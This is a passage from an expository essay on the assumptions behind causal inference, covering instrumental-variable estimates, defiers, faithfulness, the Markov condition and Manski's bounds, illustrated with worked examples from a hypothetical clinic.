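The number of assumptions depends on how they are grouped and which are stated explicitly. Imbens and Angrist state two conditions, one of which combines random assignment with the exclusion restriction. Small, Tan and colleagues (2014) list five in *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic*. Lin reaches eight by splitting up the combined condition and making the two logical principles explicit. Lin's list still omits one assumption that Small and colleagues include, that neither the treatment nor the instrument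 comes in different versions. Lin's version builds this assumption into the cards, since each patient has a single card for "if treated". The same theorem can thus be stated with two assumptions or nine, so a study that lists fewer does not necessarily assume less.

### When some patients do the opposite

Imbens and Angrist call the no-defiers assumption monotonicity and describe it as "fundamentally untestable". They think it is plausible in the draft lottery, where a man who would serve with a high number would presumably also serve with a low one. It is also plausible in a medical trial if the patients themselves decide whether to comply.

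In their counterexample, two officials screen applicants for a social programme. Official B admits more people than official A, and which official an applicant sees probably does not directly affect the outcome, so the official looks like a good instrument. But the no-defiers assumption requires B to admit every applicant whom A would admit. If the officials weigh several criteria differently, B will reject some people whom A would have admitted.

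Defiers can hide an effect completely. Suppose that 60 per cent of the clinic's patients are compliers, 10 per cent are defiers and the rest are never-takers. The treatment rates are 60 and 10 per cent, as before. If the treatment raises the compliers' chance of recovery by 0.1 and the defiers' by 0.6, the difference in recovery rates between winners and losers is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0, so the estimate is zero even though the treatment helps everyone who would ever take it.

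Sometimes it isn't clear who counts as a defier. Small and colleagues discuss studies of anti-inflammatory drugs in which the doctor's most recent prescription is used as an instrument for the current patient's drug. They imagine a patient, Dave, to whom Dr X would give a newer drug and Dr Y an older one. If Dr X's last patient got the newer drug and Dr Y's last patient the older one, Dave is a complier. If those two patients had needed the opposite drugs, Dave would be a defier, though nothing about him or his doctors would have changed. The problem does not arise in Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Winning gave nobody a reason to go without insurance, and winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have it a year later.

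Researchers can sometimes replace the "no defiers" assumption with a weaker one. De Chaisemartin (2017) warns that with defiers the estimate is a weighted difference between two groups' effects, which could be very misleading. But suppose 5 per cent of patients are defiers and 55 per cent are compliers. If some of the compliers, also 5 per cent of all patients, have the same average effect as the defiers, the two groups cancel out, and the estimate is correct for the remaining compliers, who are 50 per cent of patients. De Chaisemartin proposed this condition as a substitute for "no defiers". It is still a claim about the particular case, but it can hold even when some people plainly are defiers.

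Study design can also remove the need to assume that there are no defiers. If the clinic controls the supply of the treatment and can keep it from losers, there can be no defiers or always-takers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for people who run field experiments, works through such a case. Assignment to treatment raises the average outcome by 40, and 80 per cent of subjects are compliers, so the effect on compliers is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

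### When the letter itself helps

Imbens and Angrist say explicitly that random assignment does not guarantee the exclusion restriction, which is part of their condition. A lottery makes the winners and losers alike beforehand, but it does not limit the effects the letter has afterwards.

Suppose the letter prompts patients to rest, as in the earlier example, and resting adds 0.05 to every winner's chance of recovery whether or not she takes the treatment. The recorded rates are still 50 and 40 per cent. Of the 0.10 difference between winners and losers, 0.05 comes from the letter and 0.05 from the treatment. Since only half the patients are compliers, the treatment must raise compliers' recovery rate by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The formula still gives 0.2, twice the true effect.

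The formula divides everything that differs between winners and losers by the share of compliers, including the letter's own effect. In general,

estimate = effect on compliers + (side effect of the instrument / share of compliers).

A side effect of 0.05 therefore causes an error of 0.1 when half the patients are compliers. If the letter persuaded only 5 per cent of patients, the same side effect would cause an error of 1, the largest effect any treatment could have on a recovery rate. When an instrument is weak, even small violations of the exclusion restriction cause large errors, and a larger sample does not reduce them.

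The side effect can bias the estimate even if it doesn't reach the compliers. If the letter raises recovery by 0.05 among the never-takers alone, perhaps by leading them to see another doctor, it adds 0.02 to the difference in recovery between winners and losers and 0.04 to the estimate.

These problems don't undermine the estimate of the letter's own effect. As de Paula and Tamer (2026) point out in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, the difference between winners and losers is a causal effect of the assignment whether or not the exclusion restriction holds. The clinic can therefore say that sending the letter raises recovery by 0.10 without assuming exclusion, the absence of defiers or the existence of compliers. The clinic can use this result to decide whether to send more letters, but a doctor can't learn from it what the treatment does for patients who take it.

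### Would she, or only might she?

The theorem assumes conditional excluded middle, though this can look too trivial to count as an assumption. It applies the principle to treatment as well as recovery, so a patient either would take the treatment if she won or would not. Lin's proof relies on this to show that a loser who took the treatment must be an always-taker or a defier, which holds only if there is a fact about what she would have done had she won.

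The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepted the principle, and David Lewis rejected it. The argument against it uses a patient with only an 80 per cent chance of recovery if treated. She might have recovered and might not have, so on Lewis's side of the debate it is false both that she would have recovered if treated and that she would not have.

A defender can reply that "she would have recovered" may be true even if she had a chance of not recovering. Tomorrow's coin toss will either land heads or not, although nothing today settles which, and the same may be true of what would have happened to the patient. Lin gives defenders another argument, that the principle appears indispensable to a theory that won a Nobel Prize, and then tries to defeat that argument by doing without the principle.

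Researchers outside philosophy share this doubt. Knaeble and colleagues observe that defining compliers assumes "Laplacian determinism", meaning that each person's behaviour under each assignment is fixed in advance. Real decisions often look less settled. De Paula and Tamer imagine a subsidy that raises one person's chance of taking up a treatment from 20 to 50 per cent and another's from 70 to 75 per cent. People asked in surveys about future choices, such as whether they would buy a service, often give probabilities strictly between 0 and 100 per cent.

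Lin replaces each patient's fixed outcomes with probabilities. A patient might, for example, have an 80 per cent chance of recovery with the treatment. The treatment's effect on her is her chance of recovery with it minus her chance without it. Her degree of compliance is her chance of taking the treatment if she wins the lottery minus her chance of taking it if she loses.

Let t be a patient's chance of taking the treatment if she wins and s her chance if she loses. Let c be her chance of recovery with the treatment and d her chance without it. Her overall chance of recovery is ct + d(1 − t) if she wins and cs + d(1 − s) if she loses. The difference is (t − s)(c − d), her degree of compliance times the effect on her. Averaging this over all patients and dividing by the average degree of compliance gives

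(0.50 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.2,

which is the same calculation on the same data. But the result is now an average over all patients, with each patient weighted by how far winning raises her chance of taking the treatment.

Suppose every patient has a 10 per cent chance of getting the treatment if she loses. Winning raises this to 90 per cent for half of the patients and to 30 per cent for the other half. The treatment raises recovery by 0.25 in the first half and does nothing in the second. Treatment rates are again 60 per cent among winners and 10 per cent among losers, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2. On the original interpretation, 0.2 is the average effect on the compliers, a particular half of the patients. Here there are no compliers in that sense, and the average effect over all patients is 0.125. De Paula and Tamer show that the weighted average equals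 the average treatment effect when patients' responsiveness to the instrument is uncorrelated with how much they benefit. Here the patients who respond most to winning also benefit most, so the estimate is higher than the average effect over all patients.

Dropping a logical principle therefore leaves the estimate the same but changes the group of people whose effect it measures. This matters to a clinic that plans to treat everyone.

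Lin notes that the formula holds even if there are defiers. Assuming there are none only keeps the weights from being negative, which would mean the result was no longer an ordinary average. Small and colleagues had already derived a similar weighted average in 2014, for instruments like the doctor's last prescription. They assume that compliers outnumber defiers within each group of similar patients, so their result allows for some defiers.

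### What replaces the dropped axiom

The new derivation needs an extra assumption because it multiplies a patient's chance of treatment by her chance of recovery. Suppose a patient tends to skip her pills on the days when her illness is worst. Whether she takes them is then linked to how well she would do, and ct + d(1 − t) no longer gives her chance of recovery. To rule this out, de Paula and Tamer assume that, for patients of a given type, the chance events that decide whether they take the treatment do not affect their average outcomes. They call this assumption no within-type selection. It holds automatically in the original theorem, because nothing is left to chance once a patient's type is fixed.

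Lin instead justifies the same step with a causal diagram in which the lottery affects recovery only through treatment, and the patient's identity affects both treatment and recovery. He then applies the causal Markov condition, the principle that a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Both approaches give up conditional excluded middle and add a premise about how chance events are related. For the pill-skipping patient, whether that premise holds is a factual question that logic can't settle. Lin also suggests that defenders of conditional excluded middle might argue that such diagrams presuppose it, which would undo the result.

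A single trial can't show whether patients' responses are fixed or random, because both can produce identical treatment and recovery rates. Repeated offers can provide some evidence. If the clinic sends a patient the same letter several times and she accepts only some of the time, her response to winning isn't stable. A determinist can reply that her circumstances changed between letters, and de Paula and Tamer accept that such tests count only against the claim that responses are both fixed in advance and constant over time.

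## How much follows from the axioms alone?

Only two of the eight assumptions behind the lottery theorem, consistency and conditional excluded middle, could pass for principles of logic. To fully meet the minimal-assumptions ideal, a researcher would have to draw causal conclusions from data and principles of this general kind, without assuming anything about the clinic. A short list of such principles is fairly safe but yields almost nothing, and the longer lists that yield a good deal more include principles that philosophers and statisticians dispute.

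### Axioms for setting a variable

The short list consists of three axioms for structural models, which *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) explains in plain words. Effectiveness means that setting a variable to a value gives it that value. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves every other variable unchanged. Consistency is composition applied to the treatment a patient actually received.

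The third axiom, reversibility, matters for feedback, such as when pain disturbs sleep and bad sleep worsens pain. If holding a patient's sleep at "bad" would make her pain severe, and holding her pain at "severe" would make her sleep bad, then by reversibility she has severe pain and bad sleep when nobody holds either fixed. This rules out a system that could also settle into mild pain and good sleep.

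The first two axioms, composition and effectiveness, are enough for models without feedback. David Galles and Pearl proved in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* that both hold in every such model and that every other general truth about its counterfactuals follows from them. Both also hold in Lewis's account of possible worlds, so anyone who accepts his logic can accept them without further assumptions. Reversibility holds in structural models with feedback but not in Lewis's account. Galles and Pearl also assume that a model's equations have exactly one solution, which implies conditional excluded middle. Joseph Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* drops that assumption, and uniqueness then needs its own axiom.

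These axioms govern what it means to set a variable, and they are true whether a treatment cures everybody or nobody.

### Identical records, different effects

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe two structural models that produce identical records. In the first, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, and half of the patients recover whether or not they are treated, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, the patients fall into four groups of equal size.

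| Share of patients | Treated in fact? | Outcome if treated | Outcome if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | ill | ill |
| 1/4 | no | recovers | ill |
| 1/4 | no | recovers | recovers |
| 1/4 | yes | recovers | recovers |

In this model, too, half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. But treating everybody would cure three quarters of the patients and treating nobody would cure half, so the average effect is 0.25. Both models satisfy all three axioms, and a million more records would not distinguish them. Consistency does exclude some values, but the treated patients' outcomes without treatment and the untreated patients' outcomes with it could be anything, so the average effect could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

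The same authors generalise the example using a hierarchy that Pearl proposed, whose three layers cover what we see, what would happen if we acted, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. In another of their models, a drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest, and doctors mostly give it to those it helps. At the first layer, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32 per cent of the others. At the second, 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent would if nobody did. The third layer concerns particular people, such as the untreated patients who died, of whom about 2 per cent would have lived had they taken the drug.

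The causal hierarchy theorem states that the layers almost always stay distinct, so data from one layer do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost always" means that a structural model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist between the second and third layers. If one variable copies another, for instance, experiments determine all the counterfactuals. There are no exceptions between the first and second layers, because for every model there is another that gives the same observations but different results under intervention.

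The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarized the lesson in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". To answer a question about interventions, a researcher needs some prior knowledge about interventions, which can come from an experiment or an assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues add that their result does not rule out causal inference in general. Combining observations with a causal diagram often identifies an effect, because each arrow missing from the diagram is a causal premise. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as narrowing the set of possible models until no counterexamples remain, and notes that researchers sometimes justify the narrowing by background or expert knowledge. The open question is whether any general principle could narrow the set instead.

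### Two principles about independence

The main candidate assumptions connect causes with probabilities. Two variables are independent if learning one tells you nothing about the other. Under the causal Markov condition, which Lin used in place of conditional excluded middle, a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Faithfulness is the assumption that independence in the data reflects missing causal links, not effects that happen to cancel. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt 2013) explains that the Markov condition lets us infer a causal connection from a statistical dependence, and faithfulness lets us infer the absence of one from independence.

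Suppose the clinic surveys its patients about pain, poor sleep and low mood in the same week, so we can't use timing to tell cause from effect. If only two causal links join these variables, and both involve sleep, four causal structures are possible.

| Structure | Diagram | Pain and mood, all patients | Pain and mood, patients who sleep equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | pain → sleep → mood | related | independent |
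| Reversed chain | pain ← sleep ← mood | related | independent |
| Common cause | pain ← sleep → mood | related | independent |
| Collider | pain → sleep ← mood | independent | related |

The first three rows are identical. If all the relationships are linear and every arrow has a standardised strength of 0.5, the correlation between pain and mood is 0.25 in each of these structures, and it is zero among patients who sleep equally well. So we cannot distinguish the three structures from the pattern of independence, however many patients answer the survey.

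The collider, where two variables cause a third, does the opposite. Pain and low mood are uncorrelated overall but have a correlation of −0.33 among patients who sleep equally well. If a patient sleeps badly despite having little pain, something else is probably keeping her awake, and low mood is a likely explanation.

When the survey shows that pain and mood are related overall but independent given sleep, a researcher can rule out the collider using only the Markov condition. To rule out the other diagrams outside the first three rows, she also needs faithfulness. A diagram that joins every pair of variables implies no independence, so under the Markov condition alone it is compatible with any data.

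The pattern holds for diagrams of any size, as long as they have no feedback and nothing is hidden. Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, uses Thomas Verma and Pearl's earlier theorem that two diagrams imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. He then shows how outside knowledge settles further arrows. If the clinic knows that the patients' pain disturbs their sleep, that one premise fixes both arrows and leaves only the chain, because an arrow from mood to sleep would create a collider. An assumption about the shape of the data can also settle arrows. Eberhardt reports that observations alone identify a single structure if the effects are linear, no common cause is hidden, and the unrecorded influences on each variable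 do not follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

The two principles can also establish a cause without any such premise about hidden factors. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) discusses three variables in a known time order, which could be a patient's distance from the clinic, her treatment and her recovery. Suppose that all three are related, but that distance is unrelated to recovery among patients with the same treatment. If a hidden factor such as severity influenced both treatment and recovery, treatment would be a collider between distance and severity. Treated patients who had travelled far would then tend to be more severe cases than those who lived nearby, so distance would predict recovery among the treated. Since it doesn't, there is no such factor, and the treatment must cause the recovery.

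### When effects cancel

That argument fails if two influences happen to offset each other. Suppose the clinic tests a treatment that improves recovery directly but also causes nausea, which slows recovery. Nausea affects 70 per cent of treated patients and 10 per cent of untreated patients.

| | Recovery rate without nausea | Recovery rate with nausea | Overall recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.5 |
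| Untreated | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 |

At either level of nausea, the treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.3. But it also raises the rate of nausea by 0.6, and nausea lowers the recovery rate by 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The direct and indirect effects sum to zero, so treatment and recovery are independent.

A researcher who relied on faithfulness would conclude that no arrow runs from treatment to recovery. Treatment and recovery are both related to nausea, and they are related to each other among patients with the same level of nausea, which is the pattern of a collider. If she did not know the order of events, she would therefore infer that recovery causes nausea. She would correctly put the average treatment effect at zero, but she would miss that giving an anti-nausea drug alongside the treatment could raise the probability of recovery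 from 0.5 to 0.85.

When the offsetting influence is a hidden common cause, even the estimate of the average effect is wrong. In an example from Robins and colleagues, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72 on a standardised scale, while unrecorded factors raise smoking by 0.9 and lower disease by 0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is then 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0, so anyone relying on faithfulness would conclude that smoking has no effect on the disease.

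The standard defence of faithfulness is that if the strengths of the arrows could take any values in a continuous range, the combinations that cancel exactly would have a total probability of zero. This argument works less well for systems that keep something constant. The body regulates its temperature, for example, so the weather and a healthy person's temperature can be almost unrelated although cold air does cool the body. The argument also doesn't single out faithfulness, since infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of probability zero. Lin and Zhang (2018) make this second objection in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* and ask why we should adopt faithfulness rather than another such assumption. In support of faithfulness, Robins and colleagues observe that statisticians rely on it without naming it whenever they drop a variable because its regression coefficient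 is close to zero.

### How much data is enough?

Near-cancellation is a practical problem, even if exact cancellation is a curiosity. If the hidden factors in the smoking example lower disease by 0.79 instead of 0.8, faithfulness holds, but the correlation between smoking and disease is only 0.009. A standard test would need about 100,000 people to detect it four times out of five. With 0.799, the correlation is 0.0009 and the test would need about ten million people. The effect of smoking is 0.72 in all three cases.

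Robins and colleagues prove this by separating two kinds of guarantee. A test is pointwise consistent if, whatever the truth is, it stops giving wrong answers once the sample is large enough. The size needed may depend on the truth, which the researcher does not know. A test is uniformly consistent if the researcher can name in advance one sample size that works whenever the effect is either zero or at least some stated amount. When hidden common causes are possible, the Markov condition and faithfulness allow pointwise consistent tests of whether an effect exists, but not uniformly consistent ones. This is because, for any sample size, some faithful model has a large effect but a correlation too small to detect.

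Random assignment removes the problem because it stops the hidden factors from influencing who gets the treatment. The difference between the groups is then the effect, and ordinary statistical methods can give the number of patients needed. Measuring every common cause does not remove the problem in general. If the causes are continuous or take many values, a uniformly consistent test still needs a further assumption, for example that the chance of recovery varies smoothly with them.

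Two of the four authors, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes, had helped develop the search methods that the theorem concerns, and the four describe its implications for observational studies as controversial. One option they list is to keep using the methods with a weaker, Bayesian guarantee. A Bayesian starts by assigning probabilities to the possible diagrams. If she gives a fixed share of the probability to diagrams without hidden common causes, the near-cancelling models matter less and less as data accumulate, and when smoking and disease really are independent she will come to believe that smoking is harmless. If she thinks that an absence of hidden causes is very improbable relative to the size of her sample, she can never settle the question from the data. Which starting point is reasonable depends on the subject, so whether the general principles yield any conclusion depends on a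 contextual premise.

Another option is to assume a stronger principle. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recovers the uniform guarantee by limiting how nearly effects may cancel among three variables that are all directly linked. But a researcher must then have a view about the size of k, which sets that limit, and it is much harder to see how one value could hold for every system than to believe that exact cancellations are rare.

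### What single experiments leave open

Experiments can replace some of these principles. For the survey of pain, sleep and mood, one experiment on sleep settles the structure. If researchers improve the sleep of a random half of the patients, only mood changes in the chain, only pain changes in the reversed chain, and both change if sleep is their common cause. Experiments on one variable at a time are always enough to find the whole diagram, given the Markov condition, faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no feedback.

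Eberhardt compares two causal structures over three recorded variables, x, y and z. In both, x causes y, y causes z, one unrecorded factor affects x and z, and another affects y and z. The only difference is that x also affects z directly in the first structure.

- Randomising x leaves x and z dependent in both structures, because x reaches z through y. Comparing cases with the same y does not help, since y is a collider between x and the second hidden factor.
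- Randomising y leaves x and z dependent in both, because of the first hidden factor.
- Randomising z cuts every arrow into z, including the one in question.

Only an experiment that sets x and y at the same time shows whether the direct arrow exists. For some versions of the two structures, every one-variable experiment gives the same probability distributions, so no statistical method could tell them apart from those experiments. In general, finding a diagram over N recorded variables can require experiments that set all but one of them at once, which few fields could carry out.

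Despite this result, randomising x still reveals the total effect of x on z, though not the route by which x affects z. The total effect is enough for a clinic deciding whether to offer the treatment, but not for one that wants to know why the treatment works.

An assumption about the form of the relationships can replace the larger experiment. Suppose the effects are linear, and one-variable experiments give an effect of 0.5 for x on y and 0.4 for y on z. If x has no direct effect on z, its total effect on z must be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the experiment on x shows 0.35, the direct effect is 0.15. Given linearity, the method works even without faithfulness and even if there is feedback. Eberhardt concludes that there is no clear ranking of assumptions, or of experiments against assumptions, since each can settle questions that another leaves open. This makes it hard to judge a conclusion by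 counting its premises, because linearity is a single, very strong assumption that makes two others unnecessary.

### Doing without faithfulness

Lin and Zhang make the best case for a short list of assumptions. They assume the Markov condition and independent observations from a stable population, but nothing about simplicity or cancellation. Under these assumptions, no method is guaranteed to eventually find the right structure, because different structures can produce identical data. Learning theorists had usually taken this as a reason to assume faithfulness as well. Lin and Zhang instead ask for the highest standard that is still achievable without it.

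Their standard has three parts. First, for each structure, a method must find the truth with enough data in almost all the models that have that structure. "Almost all" means that the exceptions are nowhere dense, so every exception has a whole region free of exceptions close to it. Second, no other method may succeed everywhere this one does and in further cases. Third, where the method is reliable, its error rate must stay low under small changes in the true probabilities. They prove that some methods meet this standard, and that every such method finds the truth only in models that satisfy Pearl's Minimality condition, which is weaker than faithfulness. A diagram violates the condition if a rival diagram accounts for all the same independences and for others that also hold in the data.

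The clinic's nausea example violates Minimality because the true diagram joins all three variables and implies no independence, while the false collider diagram implies that treatment and recovery are independent. A method that meets the standard will therefore never settle on the truth there, however many records it has. The theorem shows that a researcher who wants the other benefits has to give up these cases and proceed as if Minimality held. It does not show that such cases never occur. This is still a gain, since a rule about good methods needs less defence than a claim about the world. Minimality also needs an argument like this more than the rest of faithfulness does, because it is the part that data cannot test.

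The remaining assumptions are stronger than "only the Markov condition" suggests. The theorem assumes that a causal diagram over the recorded variables fits the system, which means that no unrecorded factor causes two of them. That is a substantial claim about the clinic's patients. At best, the method produces a set of diagrams, such as those in the first three rows of the survey table.

Schurz and Gebharter (2016), in *Causality as a theoretical concept*, ask which of these principles data could contradict. They divide the theory of causal diagrams into core axioms and extensions, which include several kinds of faithfulness, and prove that no data could contradict the core. For example, a diagram that joins every pair of variables satisfies the Markov condition whatever the data. The extended versions have more and more empirical content. If we add faithfulness, the time order and the absence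 of hidden causes to the Markov condition, the nausea data become impossible. Only the collider would fit them, and the time order rules it out because nausea comes before recovery. Such data would therefore show that at least one of the added premises was false.

The ideal of minimal assumptions favors the safest principles, but Schurz and Gebharter show that the core axioms are safe because no observation could count against them. They justify these axioms by inference to the best explanation, arguing that directed causes explain patterns of dependence that would otherwise be a mystery. This is a respectable argument, of the same kind that scientists give for particular hypotheses.

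### Is the Markov condition true?

Cartwright doubts that the Markov condition always holds. Her best-known example is a factory that makes a chemical by a process that works only 80 per cent of the time, purely by chance. The process gives off a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical, and only then. If the factory's operating is the only common cause of the chemical and the pollutant, and neither causes the other, the Markov condition implies that they are independent on days when the factory operates. Both should then appear with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on those days, but they actually appear together with probability 0.8. A researcher who trusted the condition would look for another causal link that does not exist.

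The usual reply is that "the factory operates" is too coarse a description. The reaction takes place after the working day starts and before the two products appear, and given the reaction, the chemical and the pollutant are independent. Cartwright answers that the example has no such intermediate step, since a chancy cause may produce both effects in a single act. She is right as a matter of logic, and the reply has much the same trouble with some correlations in quantum physics. For patients, schools or chemical plants, though, a finer description is nearly always available. This supports using the Markov condition in those fields, though it looks more like a well-founded generalisation about medium-sized things than an axiom of logic.

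Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, tries to explain why such inferences succeed. He appeals to systems of laws in which each variable depends on earlier ones and on outside factors that are independent of one another. If the world is like that, the Markov condition follows. The explanation then depends on the independence of the outside factors, which is disputed.

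### The dispute over independent errors

In a structural model, each equation contains an error term that stands for all unrecorded factors. The general definition allows these terms to depend on one another, as do Bareinboim and colleagues, but many users of Pearl's models assume that the terms are independent. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, agree with the statistician Philip Dawid in rejecting independence as a general assumption because it is untestable.

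In the nausea example, suppose somebody wants to know how much of the treatment's effect does not pass through nausea. One definition of this direct effect compares recovery without treatment to recovery if every patient had the treatment but also had the level of nausea she would have had without it. If the errors are independent, we can calculate this effect from the data. Ten per cent of patients would have nausea if untreated, so recovery under the hypothetical treatment is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. Recovery without treatment is 0.5, so the direct effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

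The calculation applies the treated patients' recovery rates, 0.85 and 0.35, to groups defined by how they would have felt without treatment. It therefore assumes that a patient's nausea in one situation is unrelated to her recovery in another, and nobody can observe both. The 10 per cent who would feel sick even without treatment might be frail people who respond to it differently. Even if the clinic could randomise both treatment and nausea, the results would be compatible with any direct effect from 0.25 to 0.45. Assuming independent errors narrows that range to a single number, which no randomised experiment on these variables could show to be wrong.

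Robins's own model doesn't need the extra premise, because it requires independence only within one imagined situation at a time, such as everybody being treated. This is enough to derive the Markov condition and to identify average treatment effects. It is also enough to identify a more practical version of the direct effect. If the clinic prevented nausea in everyone, treatment would raise recovery from 0.55 to 0.85. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen sort causal questions by which of the two models can answer them. They find that some of the questions that need Pearl's version arise in mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

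Richardson and Robins add that the number of additional independence claims grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and that these claims are unnecessary for most purposes. Counting "the errors are independent" as one modest axiom therefore understates how much is being assumed. A defender can say that the researcher should have included any cause shared by two error terms in the diagram. That is good advice, but following it requires knowledge of the case.

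Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, show that experiments can test some counterfactual claims, so the line between testable and untestable claims is not quite where the dispute puts it. If researchers first record which treatment each patient would choose and then assign treatments at random, they can observe how people who would have chosen one treatment fare under the other. Experiments cannot test other counterfactual claims, such as those about the probability that a patient would recover if treated and stay ill if not. Yang and Bareinboim define models that assume only what such experiments could check, and place them between the model that suffices for ordinary randomised trials and the one with fully independent errors. Models closer to the one with fully independent errors let a researcher answer more questions, but they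 rest on premises that are harder to refute.

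## Why might fewer assumptions make a conclusion more secure?

If a premise A entails a conclusion C, then C is true whenever A is, so C is at least as probable as A. If C follows only from A and B together, this reasoning shows only that C is at least as probable as A and B both being true, which cannot be more probable than A alone.

Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that a clinic's patients do not infect one another, and 80 per cent sure that the treated and untreated groups were comparable. If the two premises are independent, she can be 72 per cent sure that both hold. If she does not know how they are related, she can only say that the probability is between 70 and 80 per cent. Adding a third premise can only lower the probability that all the premises hold or leave it unchanged.

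Weaker premises make a conclusion more secure, just as fewer premises do. One premise is weaker than another if the other entails it. For example, "the two groups had equal prospects" entails "the treated patients had prospects at least as good as the untreated", so nobody can coherently think the second claim less probable than the first. A logical principle that is certain to be true adds no risk of error. A conclusion that followed from the data and such principles alone would be as secure as the data, which is why the minimal-assumptions ideal ranks axioms above other premises.

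This argument needs no facts about medicine or economics, but it sets only a minimum for the conclusion's probability. A conclusion can be true even if its premises are false. The clinic's groups might differ in two unrecorded ways that happen to offset each other, and the effect would still be 0.2. So a long list of doubtful assumptions means that the argument relying on them gives little reason to believe the conclusion, not that the conclusion is improbable.

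### Manski's law

In a 2003 book, the economist Charles Manski proposed the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that an inference becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2011) places the law within a simple scheme in which assumptions plus data yield conclusions. With the same data, stronger assumptions yield stronger conclusions, and an analyst who makes strong enough assumptions can reach any conclusion with certainty.

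If "stronger" means "entails the other", the law is close to the probability argument, except that credibility need not fall when the extra assumption is certain. But Manski openly treats credibility as subjective. Two analysts can agree on the logic and still disagree about the conclusion because one of them doesn't believe a premise. If no available data could refute that premise, they may disagree for ever without either making a logical error. Weak assumptions also have a social advantage, since more people will accept what follows from them.

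Researchers also have reasons to assume too much. Manski recalls a perhaps apocryphal story about an economist who gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range. "Ranges are for cattle," Johnson replied. "Give me a number." In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American legislation, predicted that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, with no margin of error. For the following decade it offered only a broad range. Manski accepts that distant forecasts are less certain, but he thinks the forecast for the first ten years was uncertain too.

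Manski's position differs from Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts, which he rejects as a guide to policy. A causal diagram with one arrow removed is simpler than the full diagram, but it assumes more, because leaving out an arrow means assuming that an effect does not exist. Choosing the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the data also adds an assumption, because the data alone do not single out one of them.

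Manski's *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) restates the law in the same words and acknowledges its limits. The law applies to a fixed body of data, so better data can ease the dilemma, and it does not tell an analyst which assumptions to accept. Manski recommends a "layered" analysis that starts with weak, widely credible assumptions and adds stronger ones one at a time. The economist Elie Tamer has suggested the reverse, starting from a full model and relaxing its most worrying parts. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) likewise advises researchers to report how much each assumption narrows the result.

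### Bounds for the clinic

Bounds are the range of effects that data and weak assumptions leave possible. Manski published bounds of this kind for treatment effects in 1990. The clinic's records, in which 30 of 50 treated patients and 20 of 50 untreated patients recovered, are enough to calculate such bounds.

If we know nothing about how the 50 untreated patients would have fared with the treatment, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered. So if everyone had the treatment, between 30 and 80 patients in 100 would recover. By the same reasoning, between 20 and 70 would recover if nobody had it. The effect of the treatment therefore lies between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

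| Added assumption | Recovery if all treated | Recovery if none treated | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.6 |
| The treatment never harms | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.6 |
| The treated were the better prospects | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.7 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Both of these | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Exchangeability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

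"The treatment never harms" means that everyone who would recover without it would also recover with it. Economists call this monotone treatment response. The 20 untreated patients who recovered would have recovered with the treatment too, and the 20 treated patients who stayed ill would have stayed ill without it. So at least 50 patients would recover if everyone had the treatment, and at most 50 if nobody did. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* points out that this assumption is informative even about a treatment that nobody has received. If 40 per cent of patients recover without a drug that never harms, at least 40 per cent would recover with it.

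"The treated were the better prospects" means that the treated group would have done at least as well as the untreated group under either option. The untreated group's recovery rate with the treatment would then have been at most 0.6, and the treated group's rate without it at least 0.4. The assumption would hold if doctors chose the milder cases for treatment. In the earlier version of the clinic where they did so and the treatment did nothing, the true effect is zero. Every range in the table contains zero, while the single figure from exchangeability is wrong.

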